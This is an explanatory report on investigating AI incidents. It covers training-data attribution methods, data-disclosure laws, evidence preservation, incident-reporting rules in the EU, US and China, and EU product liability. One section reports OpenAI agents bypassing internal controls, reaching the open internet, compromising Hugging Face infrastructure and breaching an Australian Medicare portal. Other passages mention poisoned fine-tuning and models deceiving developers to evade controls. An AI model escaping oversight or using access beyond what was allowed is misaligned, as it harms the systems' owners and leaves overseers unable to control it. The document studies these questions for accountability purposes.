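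Large language models make the calculation much harder. The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, so a model with a billion weights would need a billion billion entries. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Roger Grosse and others at Anthropic applied the method to models with up to 52 billion weights by taking several shortcuts:

- They treated different layers as independent and approximated each layer's part of the Hessian with smaller tables of numbers.
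- They calculated influence through only some of the weights, leaving out those that control attention.
- They searched a selection of the training text, partly chosen for having words in common with the output.

The formula also assumes that training has reached a point where small changes to the weights cannot reduce the error. Developers usually stop training large models before then.

Grosse and colleagues found that influence was typically spread over many training texts. If thousands of documents each contributed slightly to a harmful answer, an investigator may not find one document or dataset that was mainly responsible. The estimates were also sensitive to wording, and a training text that contained the relevant phrases in the opposite order had almost no influence.

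To check an attribution method properly, researchers remove different parts of the training data, retrain the model each time, and compare its outputs with the method's predictions. This is too expensive for the largest models, so the evidence comes mostly from smaller models and indirect tests. The results are mixed:

- ***Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*** (2024), by Zhe Li and others, tested tasks that an investigator might need, such as finding harmful examples in fine-tuning data. Influence functions performed poorly in most settings.
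- ***Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*** (2024), by Tyler Chang and others, covered a model with 8 billion weights and a training corpus of more than 160 billion tokens. Their method was better than a keyword search at finding texts that influenced an answer, but the keyword search was better at finding texts that stated the relevant fact.
- ***MAGIC*** (2025), by Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom, predicted the effects of removing data almost perfectly in tests on smaller models and fine-tuning. The method calculates influence through the whole training process, with the same data order and random choices. This can cost at least as much as training the model again for each output.

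The texts a model learned something from may therefore not be the ones that look most like its answer. MAGIC's accuracy also depends on unusually complete records, because the investigator has to reproduce the original training run. For a large model, the best approach is probably to find suspicious examples with a method that takes less compute, then retrain a small version of the model, or repeat the fine-tuning, without them.

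### What a description of the data leaves out

Training metadata can also help an investigator decide where to look. Suppose the bank's records name the clerk who labelled a batch of loans in 2017. An auditor checks a sample, finds many mistakes and retrains the model with corrected labels. The weight on debt changes from −3 to −2, which shows that the bad labels affected the model.

They did not necessarily cause a particular refusal. The woman with an income of €30,000, 2 years in her job and a debt of €10,000 would now score 2 × 3 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 6, still below 8. Another applicant with the same job history and debt but an income of €40,000 would go from 7 to 8 and get the loan. The auditor found the mistake through the note, but would have to retrain the model and rescore the applicants to find out which of them it had harmed.

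An investigator may struggle even to establish what was in a language model's training data. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that a model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it in a test. It can also combine fragments of other texts into an exact copy of a passage that was not in its training data. So testing whether a model reproduces a document cannot prove whether developers trained it on that document.

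Shen and colleagues also observe that fair data is neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair model. Developers can compensate for unfair data by giving more weight to an underrepresented group during training, and they can make other choices that introduce a bias even when the data is fair. A list of datasets would not include those choices.

A developer can disclose training data by describing it or by giving access to it. A description might give the sources, dates and cleaning methods. Access might mean asking whether a certain document was used, seeing a sample, or seeing everything. An outsider can more easily check that a disclosed document was used than that the developer disclosed every document, because the outsider doesn't know which missing ones to look for.

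Shen and colleagues identify three fallacies in laws that require developers to disclose information about their data.

**The specification gap** is the difference between what a law aims to achieve and the information it requires. For example, people who want to know whether a developer used their personal data need to be able to ask about that data, but current laws such as California's AB 2013 require only general descriptions. Investigating an incident usually requires even more detail, because investigators have to connect particular data to particular behaviour.

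**The enforcement gap** arises when nobody makes sure that disclosures are complete and true. Shen and colleagues compare AI disclosures with the American nutrition labels that inspired many of them. In 1994, the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of randomly sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency won only two court injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008. California's unfair competition law caps penalties for violating AB 2013 at $2,500 per violation. Developers who describe their data fully may expose themselves to copyright or privacy claims that cost far more.

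**The impact gap** remains when accurate information changes nothing. Users may not understand it or may have no better product to choose, and companies may respond in unhelpful ways. For example, after American law required food labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient because companies faced less risk from declaring too much than too little. An AI developer could similarly list thousands of sources without indicating which mattered.

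An incident investigator can overcome some of these problems because she has expertise, a specific question and perhaps legal power to demand more information. She could use a public summary to decide which records to request. But if the summary is vague or false, she may examine the wrong dataset, and she cannot correct the summary by querying the finished model.

### Who can reach the evidence

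Dehghantanha and Homayoun list the evidence about an AI system in the order it tends to disappear. Investigators should normally follow this order, collecting the most fragile evidence first.

| Evidence, most fragile first | How long it lasts | Who can usually reach it |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory of the AI chips** | The system may overwrite it during or just after a request | Almost nobody, unless someone set up recording beforehand |
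| **Everything the model read for one answer**, including instructions and retrieved documents | Lost with the request unless someone logged it | The party running the assistant |
| **Messages passing to and from tools** | Lost unless someone captured them at the time | The party running the assistant |
| **Memory of the server and agent software** | Changes as the software runs | Whoever runs the server |
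| **Logs** | As long as the company keeps them, if it made any | Deployer or provider |
| **Document store** | Changes whenever someone adds or removes a document | Usually the deployer |
| **Agent's saved memory and action records** | Lasts if the software saved them | Usually the deployer |
| **Weights and saved versions of the model** | Fairly stable | Provider |
| **Training data and history** | Most stable | Provider or original developer |

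The most durable evidence is often the hardest for outsiders to get. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's imagined case of the financial assistant, only the provider can link the bad advice to poisoned fine-tuning examples, and it does so with high confidence. The firm using the assistant cannot check whether the poisoned training and the suspicious entry in its document store worked together. The regulator has to study a surrogate model that imitates the assistant's observed behaviour, so it has low confidence in any explanation of the cause.

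The provider's confidence seems too high if it rests only on training-data attribution. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say that such methods provide indications rather than automatic proof, and that for large models they are often approximate and hard to reproduce. The provider would have a much stronger case if it repeated the fine-tuning without the suspect examples and the bad advice stopped. An outside expert should be able to repeat that test, since the provider may prefer to blame a malicious data supplier rather than its own checks.

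A client who lost money is in a weaker position than any of these investigators. She has her own messages and perhaps a bank statement. She cannot see which documents the assistant retrieved, whether other clients received the same advice, or what was in the training data. By the time she finds a lawyer, the firm may have deleted the logs and the provider may have replaced the model.

### What to preserve

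Companies therefore need to preserve evidence before anyone knows the cause. Besides the records that Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep, such as logs and change histories, an investigator needs a copy of anything that might change:

- the document store, the agent's memory, and the instructions and settings as they stood at the time of the incident
- the weights, including intermediate versions from training where the developer saved them
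- the training data, the order in which training used them and the random settings, if someone may need to reproduce the training run
- a record of who handled each item and when, so that others can check whether anyone altered it

The company can calculate a hash of each file, a short code that will almost certainly be different if anyone changes even one character. It can give the hash to a regulator immediately without revealing the file. If the regulator later obtains the file, it can recalculate the hash and compare the two. A match shows that the file has not changed since the company made the first hash, but not that it was complete or accurate then.

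Investigators also need to know exactly which model was running. In the Uber case, NTSB recorded the software version as 2018.071.3p1, which distinguishes it from the improved version that Uber tested later. A chatbot's name is much less precise. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT under the same name. A screenshot labelled "GPT-4o" would not identify the version behind a harmful answer, and after the rollback an ordinary user could no longer query the April version.

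Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for model version attestation, a verifiable, time-stamped proof of which version produced an output. The proof would also cover the settings, the state of the document store and the surrounding software. A provider could, for example, attach a signed code to each answer and keep the matching files. A regulator could then confirm that it was testing the right system without the provider publishing the weights.

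The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, but Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that it does not define this kind of proof. The provider's signature would also depend on the provider's honesty, because its software could sign the name of one model while running another. An independent service or secure hardware would have to confirm which files were in use when the assistant answered.

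## Do incident-reporting laws give regulators these records?

The law can require a company that holds the evidence about its own incident to report the incident, to hand over the design and training records that might explain it, or both. Suppose the bank discovers that its model has been wrongly refusing newcomers. Its report might be a page long, with the model's name and version, the date of discovery and a guess at the cause. To check that guess, a regulator would need the training files, the rule that ignores work done abroad, and the pre-release test results.

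Most of the new AI laws require only something like the one-page report. The EU's AI Act and China's rules on generative AI also entitle authorities to the records, but European authorities cannot yet use much of that right.

### Reporting a serious incident under the AI Act

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check whether products comply with EU law. In Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

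- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Wrongly refusing newcomers could breach fundamental-rights obligations, because it may be discriminatory.

The European Commission's *Article 73*, a consolidated text from 27 July 2026, requires the provider to report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The provider must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died. The limit is two days for disrupted infrastructure and for a "widespread infringement", which roughly means one that harms people in several member states. The provider can send an incomplete report and finish it later.

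The 15 days can start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident. If the bank notices the problem on 1 March, the software firm that built the model may have to report by 16 March, even if the bank was slow to tell it. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the Commission's draft guidance expects deployers to tell providers within 24 hours. The firm adds that, under Article 73, companies in sectors with equivalent reporting rules, such as finance, need to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

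After reporting, the provider investigates its own system, assesses the risk and corrects the fault. It has to cooperate with the authorities, who must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect later findings about the cause.

The rule in Article 73 is weaker than a duty to preserve evidence. The provider must inform the authorities before it alters the system, but it doesn't need their permission or have to keep a copy of the original. It is also unclear whether an urgent repair counts as an investigation. Taylor Wessing describes the rule more broadly, as a ban on any alteration of this kind before the authorities have been informed. A careful provider would save the old version before repairing anything.

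The report itself contains little about design or training. According to Sidhu and colleagues, a provider filling in the Commission's draft template identifies the product by its database number and its software and firmware versions, then describes what went wrong and the likely cause. The provider can wait until its final report to give a definite cause.

Article 73 also excludes many incidents because it covers only high-risk systems. Credit scoring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but general assistants such as Copilot, ChatGPT and Grok are not covered unless a provider offers them for a listed use. Article 73 does not apply to cars either, so a crash like the one in Tempe would come under vehicle law.

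### Access to data, documents and source code

A separate article, the European Commission's *Article 74*, requires providers to give market surveillance authorities "full access" to their documentation and to the data they used to train, validate and test a high-risk system. This access can be remote where suitable, and it is limited to what the authorities need for their work.

This gives the authority more than training metadata, since it can examine the data itself. In the bank's case, the authority would normally be the financial supervisor, which could open the old loan files and find the ones the clerk mislabelled.

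Source code has stronger protection. An authority must give reasons for its request and meet two conditions:

- It needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.
- It has exhausted the tests and checks it can do with the data and documentation, or they have proved insufficient.

These conditions suit an official checking compliance better than one looking for the cause of an accident. A provider could argue that its system met every requirement and still failed, so the authority doesn't need the code. The authority could reasonably reply that the requirements include accuracy and robustness, and that a serious failure usually raises doubts about both. But it would still have to work through the documents and tests before it could get the code, and that could take months.

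Article 74 doesn't mention learned weights. For a large neural network, this omission could matter more than the limits on source code, because the code that runs the network contains little of what it learned. An authority might still get the weights through its general powers to examine products, or it might test the model through the provider's servers without taking a copy.

*Article 78* requires authorities to keep what they receive confidential and to protect trade secrets, including source code. This duty also binds the Commission and anyone else who helps apply the Act, according to the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers.

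Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that this arrangement favours companies, because regulators face a high and undefined standard while a company can often obstruct access just by claiming secrecy. Companies may well cause delay by disputing whether each request is necessary. But Article 78 does not entitle a provider to refuse a necessary request because the answer contains a trade secret. It limits what authorities can ask for and how they handle the information, and it lists effective inspections and investigations among the interests they must protect.

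### What applies in December 2026

The July 2026 amendments, published as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed three sections of the Act's Chapter III. These sections determine which systems are high-risk, what those systems must be like, and what their providers and deployers must do. The main dates are now as follows:

- **2 August 2025:** The rules for general-purpose models and the confidentiality rules in Article 78 began to apply.
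- **2 August 2026:** The rest of the Act began to apply, except for the parts with their own dates. Articles 73, 74 and 75 are in this group.
- **2 December 2027:** The postponed sections will apply to the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment.
- **2 August 2028:** They will apply to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

Sources disagree about when providers must start reporting under Article 73. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page by Latvia's central bank, gives December 2027 and August 2028. The wording of the amendments supports the earlier date, because they postpone only the sections of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX.

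The Latvian dates are probably right in practice because the rules that make a system high-risk are not in force. For the same reason, nobody may yet be able to use the right to an explanation in Article 86. The documentation and logs that an authority would want to see under Article 74 are also among the postponed requirements. A regulator who demanded them today might find that the provider had never made them and had not been required to.

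High-risk systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly, and the exemption also covers new units of an existing type and model. A software firm could therefore sell the same loan-scoring model to another bank in 2029 without having to report incidents under Article 73.

The amendments also moved machinery out of the Act's ordinary rules for high-risk products. The Commission must add equivalent requirements, including incident reporting, to the separate machinery regulation by August 2028.

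### General-purpose models and the AI Office

The rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, are already in force. The provider of a model powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the duty to "keep track of, document and report" relevant information "without undue delay". The Commission has published a template for these reports and says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

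The Act sets no reporting deadline in days, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and others signed in 2025, gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack involving their model. Their reports should describe the chain of events, and eventually the root cause, with the outputs and failed safeguards that contributed to it. Signatories also promise to keep the documentation for at least five years.

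The AI Office can obtain design and training records too. Providers of general-purpose models must document each model's architecture, design choices and training data, much as Annex IV requires for high-risk systems. Some free and open-source models without systemic risk are exempt. Providers must give this documentation to the AI Office on request. If it isn't enough to assess compliance, the Office can evaluate the model and request access to it, including its source code. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has also been able to fine providers that refuse.

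This is probably the strongest right to such records that any regulator in Europe or the United States now has over the developers of leading language models. But it exists to check compliance and assess systemic risk, so someone investigating an ordinary incident would have to connect the incident to one of those purposes.

The July amendments also gave the AI Office a larger role in supervising finished products. The European Commission's *Article 75* makes it the only supervisor of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT, for example, is built on its provider's own model. If such a system is high-risk, its provider must report serious incidents to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The financial supervisor generally still oversees banks' own systems.

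New articles set out what the Office can do to a provider under its supervision. It can:

- ask for information informally, or demand it in a binding decision
- enter business premises in the EU, copy records, and seal rooms and files during an inspection
- question staff and record their answers
- order the provider to give access to its system and explain it
- order the provider to keep all data and documents needed to check compliance

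A provider can ignore an informal request, but the Office can fine it for a misleading answer. A provider that defies a binding decision can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. The power to question staff could be especially useful, since engineers may remember why they chose a design even if nobody wrote the reason down.

These powers already exist, but the Office can use them only to supervise compliance with duties that are in force. Few of those duties apply to an assistant that is not high-risk. They include the bans on certain manipulative practices and the requirement to tell people they are talking to a machine.

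If a national authority is investigating a high-risk system built on another company's general-purpose model, and the model's developer will not cooperate, the authority can ask the AI Office to obtain the information. Within 30 days, the Office must pass on whatever it considers relevant. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagined a case in which only the model's provider could see the poisoned training examples. A regulator could not make such a request in that exact case, because general financial advice is not on the high-risk list, but in a similar case involving a high-risk system, it might be the only way to learn about the examples.

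The AI Office may use the information it collects under its new powers only for the purposes of the Act. A person harmed by the system cannot get a copy just by asking and would have to rely on civil evidence rules.

### American and Chinese rules

In a Reuters explainer, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no US federal law that broadly requires developers to disclose a model's dangerous behaviour before it causes concrete harm. Older laws cover some incidents. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires companies to notify people about certain leaks of personal information.

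California's SB 53 has required developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk

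The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Most harmful incidents fall far below these thresholds.

An incident report to California has to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally, so the state receives no training records. Companies that remove trade secrets from their published safety documents must keep the full versions for five years, but they don't have to send them to anyone after an incident.

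New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Sidhu and colleagues report that it adopted California's definition, whereas an earlier version covered only incidents that caused at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the reporting deadline as 72 hours.

Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. Auditors will have reason to read internal records before anything goes wrong, which could make it harder for a company to change its stated reasons afterwards. But an audit covers a company's general practices, so regulators may still have to demand the records of a particular incident themselves.

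Carmakers have had a stricter reporting duty since 2021, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, they have five days to report a serious crash if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies can ask it to withhold the software version and their written account of the crash, which are among the most useful parts for an outside investigator.

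Companies can leave important facts out of such reports, as Cruise did after a crash in San Francisco in October 2023. Another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company later agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, and admitted in a separate criminal case that it had filed a false report. Officials could establish the truth because the car had recorded video. A regulator who receives only a company's description of a language-model agent would have nothing similar to check it against.

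China's rules come closest to a direct duty to explain how a model was made. Article 19 of its 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* requires providers to cooperate with official inspections. On request, they must explain the sources, size and types of their training data, their labelling rules and how their algorithms work, and give technical help. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential.

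Authorities can ask for this training metadata without waiting for an incident. But the provider writes the explanation they receive, and the measures don't clearly entitle them to the datasets. The authorities also use the measures to control political content, so their inspections may have little to do with accidents. Because the explanations are confidential, outsiders can't judge how detailed they are.

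| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Content | Recipient | Public or confidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, high-risk systems** | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements | Product and version, what went wrong, likely cause | National authority or AI Office | Confidential |
| **EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk** | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Chain of events, root cause, corrective measures | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Confidential |
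| **California SB 53** | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Date, reason it qualifies, short description, whether use was internal | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an appropriate authority | Confidential, with anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
| **New York RAISE Act** (from 2027) | Same definition as California | 72 hours | Description of the incident | State office for AI developers | Report goes to the state; developers publish their safety frameworks |
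| **US crash reporting** | Serious crash with automated driving in use | 5 days | Vehicle, place, injuries, speed, software version, written account | NHTSA | Public, with some parts withheld |
| **China's 2023 measures** | Illegal content or use; separately, an official inspection | No fixed number of days | In an inspection: training data, labelling rules, how the algorithm works | Cyberspace Administration and other authorities | Confidential |

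### Two OpenAI incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had bypassed internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Merken and Scarcella mention no law that required OpenAI to disclose this.

The incident doesn't clearly fit California's definition. No deaths or injuries were reported, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Bypassing a control does not necessarily involve deception, and the deception rule would not apply if the agents were in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Laws on leaked personal data could have required a notice, but mainly from Hugging Face, whose systems the agents had entered.

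The EU's rules for general-purpose models fit better because the Code covers serious cyberattacks. OpenAI could still have had grounds not to report, because the Act excludes research and testing on a model before it reaches the market. That exclusion doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, but lawyers could argue about whether agents that escape onto the internet are in such a test. Any report OpenAI sent to the AI Office would be confidential, so outsiders can't tell from the public record whether the rule worked.

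The other incident took longer to come out. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government was not told until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

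Three months is far longer than any fixed deadline in the table, but OpenAI didn't necessarily break any of those laws. The deadlines generally run from when a company discovers an incident, which may be long after it happened. Under the Californian and New York laws, developers report to those states, and neither law requires them to warn a foreign government whose systems their agent has entered. Australia's data breach law mainly puts the duty to notify on the organisation that holds the data, and that organisation can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed.

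OpenAI published more than the American laws seem to have required. By 16 October it had described 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). These descriptions are useful for spotting patterns, but OpenAI decided what to include. An Australian investigator who wanted to know why the agent entered the portal would need its logs, its instructions and the rewards OpenAI used in training, none of which the American reporting laws would provide.

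### Gaps in what regulators learn

Some of these problems come from disagreement about what incident reports are for. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a report could contain enough information to analyse the cause, or just enough for an authority to decide whether to investigate. The OECD's proposed format is closer to the first, with detailed questions about failures in the data, the model and the wider system. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, would ask for model cards and datasheets. The Commission's template requires much less information at the start, which makes sense only if somebody investigates afterwards.

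On its form, the Commission asks for an incident's end date without defining it, so one company might give the date it repaired the system and another the date the harm stopped. Its questions about who was affected focus on users, but the patients whose data is in the Medicare portal were not users of OpenAI's agent, and neither was Hugging Face.

Companies also fail to notice many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The signs of a problem may be spread among the model's developer, a cloud company and the business using the model, so that none of them sees every sign. Some harms also look trivial one at a time. The bank would probably not file a report about one wrongly refused newcomer, and the definitions don't make clear whether 225 such refusals count as one incident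 or 225.

Lawmakers could also require companies to report near misses, as some other high-risk industries do. A flaw like EchoLeak would then be reportable. Authorities would learn about more design faults early but would have many more reports to read. Sidhu and colleagues leave open how broad the reporting duty should be.

Requiring companies to report more kinds of events would not by itself preserve the evidence. Suppose a company deletes its logs after 30 days, discovers an incident 20 days after it happened and reports it 15 days later. The logs from the day of the incident will have been deleted five days before the report. From December 2027, providers and deployers of the high-risk systems in Annex III will have to keep logs for at least six months. For other systems under its supervision, the AI Office can order a company to keep its records, but it has to know about the incident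 first.

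## Can courts use secret records as evidence and keep them secret?

A person harmed by an AI system cannot use a regulator's powers to see the developer's records. She can sue, but she normally has to prove her case, and the company she is suing holds most of the evidence and may call it a trade secret.

The EU has rewritten its product liability rules with this problem in mind. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. Software, including cloud-based AI systems, counts as a product, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer.

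The Directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers older products. But if an update or continued learning substantially changes an AI system, the Directive's preamble treats the changed system as newly released.

People can claim under the Directive only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data. They can't claim for property they use only for work or data they use for work. Purely financial loss, discrimination and privacy violations are not enough by themselves. An injured cyclist can therefore use the Directive, but the woman whom the bank refused a loan can't, and neither could people whose confidential data leaked through a flaw like EchoLeak.

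### One claim, step by step

Suppose that in 2028 a new car with assisted driving hits a woman on a cargo bike at dusk. She breaks a leg and claims €60,000 from the carmaker. (All the facts and figures in this example are invented.)

Under Article 9, she first has to present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. She has her hospital records, a police report confirming that assisted driving was on, and a video from another driver in which the car never slows down. She doesn't yet have to say what was wrong with the software.

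The carmaker must then disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. It may also have to compile new documents from what it already holds, such as a table of every test involving a cargo bike. According to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026), Denmark's draft law lets courts order such new documents, but Finland's lets them decide only how a company presents existing evidence.

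The carmaker has to disclose only evidence "at its disposal", which could cause her trouble. If another firm trained the car's neural network and never gave the carmaker its training records, the carmaker has none to disclose, and the Directive doesn't regulate disclosure by third parties. She would do better to sue both companies, since the maker of a defective component is liable too. The carmaker can also ask her for evidence, for example about whether her lights were working.

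The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If the carmaker has to reveal a secret, the court can restrict who reads the documents or attends the hearings, and it can have the transcripts redacted. These restrictions can continue after the case ends.

| What she asks for | What the court might order | Who would see it |
|---|---|---|
| **Log of the last 30 seconds** | Full disclosure | Both sides |
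| **Braking thresholds** | Full disclosure | Lawyers, experts and one person from each side |
| **Tests with cyclists** | The results, with a new table of cargo-bike tests | Lawyers, experts and one person from each side |
| **Training data** | Numbers and types of images, and the labelling rules | Lawyers and experts |
| **Source code and weights** | No copy, but her expert may run the software at the carmaker's premises | Her expert |

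A first disclosure order can be too narrow. If the log shows that the system misclassified a cyclist's bike as a parked trailer, she has a good reason to go back to court and ask for a sample of the labelled images.

The court can also require the carmaker to present the evidence in an "easily understandable manner", if the cost and effort are proportionate. A timeline like the one the NTSB published after the Tempe crash would be far more useful to a judge than gigabytes of sensor files. The carmaker would write the timeline, so her expert should be able to check it against the original log.

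Under Article 10, the injured person must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But if the carmaker fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the car was defective. The court must also presume a defect if she shows that the car broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

The safety-rule presumption may help a claimant against a company that kept no records and so has nothing to withhold. The preamble gives the example of a product that lacks logging equipment required by law. If no law required the log, its absence doesn't trigger the presumption.

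A company might also prefer the presumption to disclosure. If its test results would help 5,000 other injured people, losing one €60,000 case is a cheap way to keep the results secret. The Directive leaves other penalties for refusing to disclose to national law, and Freeman and colleagues report that Finland's draft rules out fines and enforcement by bailiffs for the orders it covers.

### When the evidence explains too little

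Suppose the carmaker discloses everything the court orders. The log shows that the system kept changing its classification of the bike, and the training data contains few cargo bikes in poor light. Her expert simulates 200 approaches to a cargo bike at dusk and 200 to an ordinary bicycle. The software fails to brake 12 times for the cargo bike and once for the bicycle, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The carmaker replies that the simulator draws cargo bikes badly, and nobody can tell from the network's weights whether the network would misread a real one.

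The claimant doesn't have to explain why the network failed. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, so reliable tests of the network's behaviour could be enough to prove a defect. But the tests are open to doubt, and many countries require proof to a high degree of probability.

Article 10 has a further presumption for cases like hers. The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if, despite the disclosure, she faces excessive difficulties in proving them, particularly because of technical complexity, and shows that they are likely. The preamble lists machine learning as a source of complexity. It also says that she has to argue that her difficulties are excessive but doesn't have to prove it or explain the AI system's characteristics.

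After this step, the carmaker loses if the question stays open, even though nobody understands the network any better. Under the ordinary rule, the cyclist would lose, although she had no part in choosing the technology. The preamble's justification for the change is that manufacturers have expert knowledge and are better informed. They can also test a system for longer before selling it, or include the cost of compensation in its price.

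How much this helps her depends on the country, because the Directive doesn't define "likely". Suppose the judge thinks there is a 65% chance the car was defective. A German judge normally has to be convinced to a degree that silences reasonable doubt, so the claimant would lose without the presumption. In an Irish civil case, she only has to show that a defect is more likely than not, so 65% would be enough even without it. If the judge put the chance at 30%, she would probably lose in both countries, and she would still bear the risk that a defect can't be proved because the system is a black box.

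### How the carmaker can fight back

The carmaker has the right to rebut every one of these presumptions. It could do so in several ways:

- **Better tests.** It could drive towards a real cargo bike at dusk 300 times and brake successfully each time. If the true failure rate were even 1%, a run like that would have only a 5% chance of happening. The simulated failure rate of 6% would then look like a fault in the simulator.
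- **Physics.** A car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 14 metres to stop. If she rode out from behind a van 8 metres ahead, no system could have avoided her. Immediate braking would still have reduced the impact to about 32 km/h, so she could argue that a defect made her injuries worse.
- **Another cause.** The log might show that the driver was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the brakes. This defeats her claim only if the defect played no part. If both contributed, the carmaker still owes her full compensation.
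- **An undiscoverable defect.** The carmaker escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. What its own engineers knew is irrelevant.

A carmaker could hardly succeed with the last defence just by saying that neural networks are unpredictable. According to the preamble, a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and the behaviour causes harm. Countries can also exclude the defence, as Finland plans to.

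Most of these answers require the carmaker to use its own records, so secrecy becomes less valuable to it. It can withhold its tests and probably lose, or show them to the court under restrictions and perhaps win. But the presumption can also let the cyclist get her €60,000 without anyone finding out why the network misread her bike, in which case other cargo bike riders would be no safer.

### National laws and the withdrawn directive

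The Directive takes effect through national laws, which were due by 9 December 2026. With less than four months left, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known public progress.

Germany has since passed its law and published it on 27 October. Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on a directive directly against a private company. The courts must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but may be unable to create a new presumption that way.

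National versions also differ. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden propose less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumption easier to use there. The German government's bill, the Bundestag's *Drucksache 21/4297*, presumes a defect only if the company withholds evidence after a court orders disclosure, so ignoring a lawyer's letter does not trigger the presumption.

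The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 for claims based on fault, would have helped some of the people this one leaves out. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* explains that courts could have requested evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presumed that a fault caused the harm. If national law supported her discrimination claim, the refused loan applicant might have used those rules to get evidence for it.

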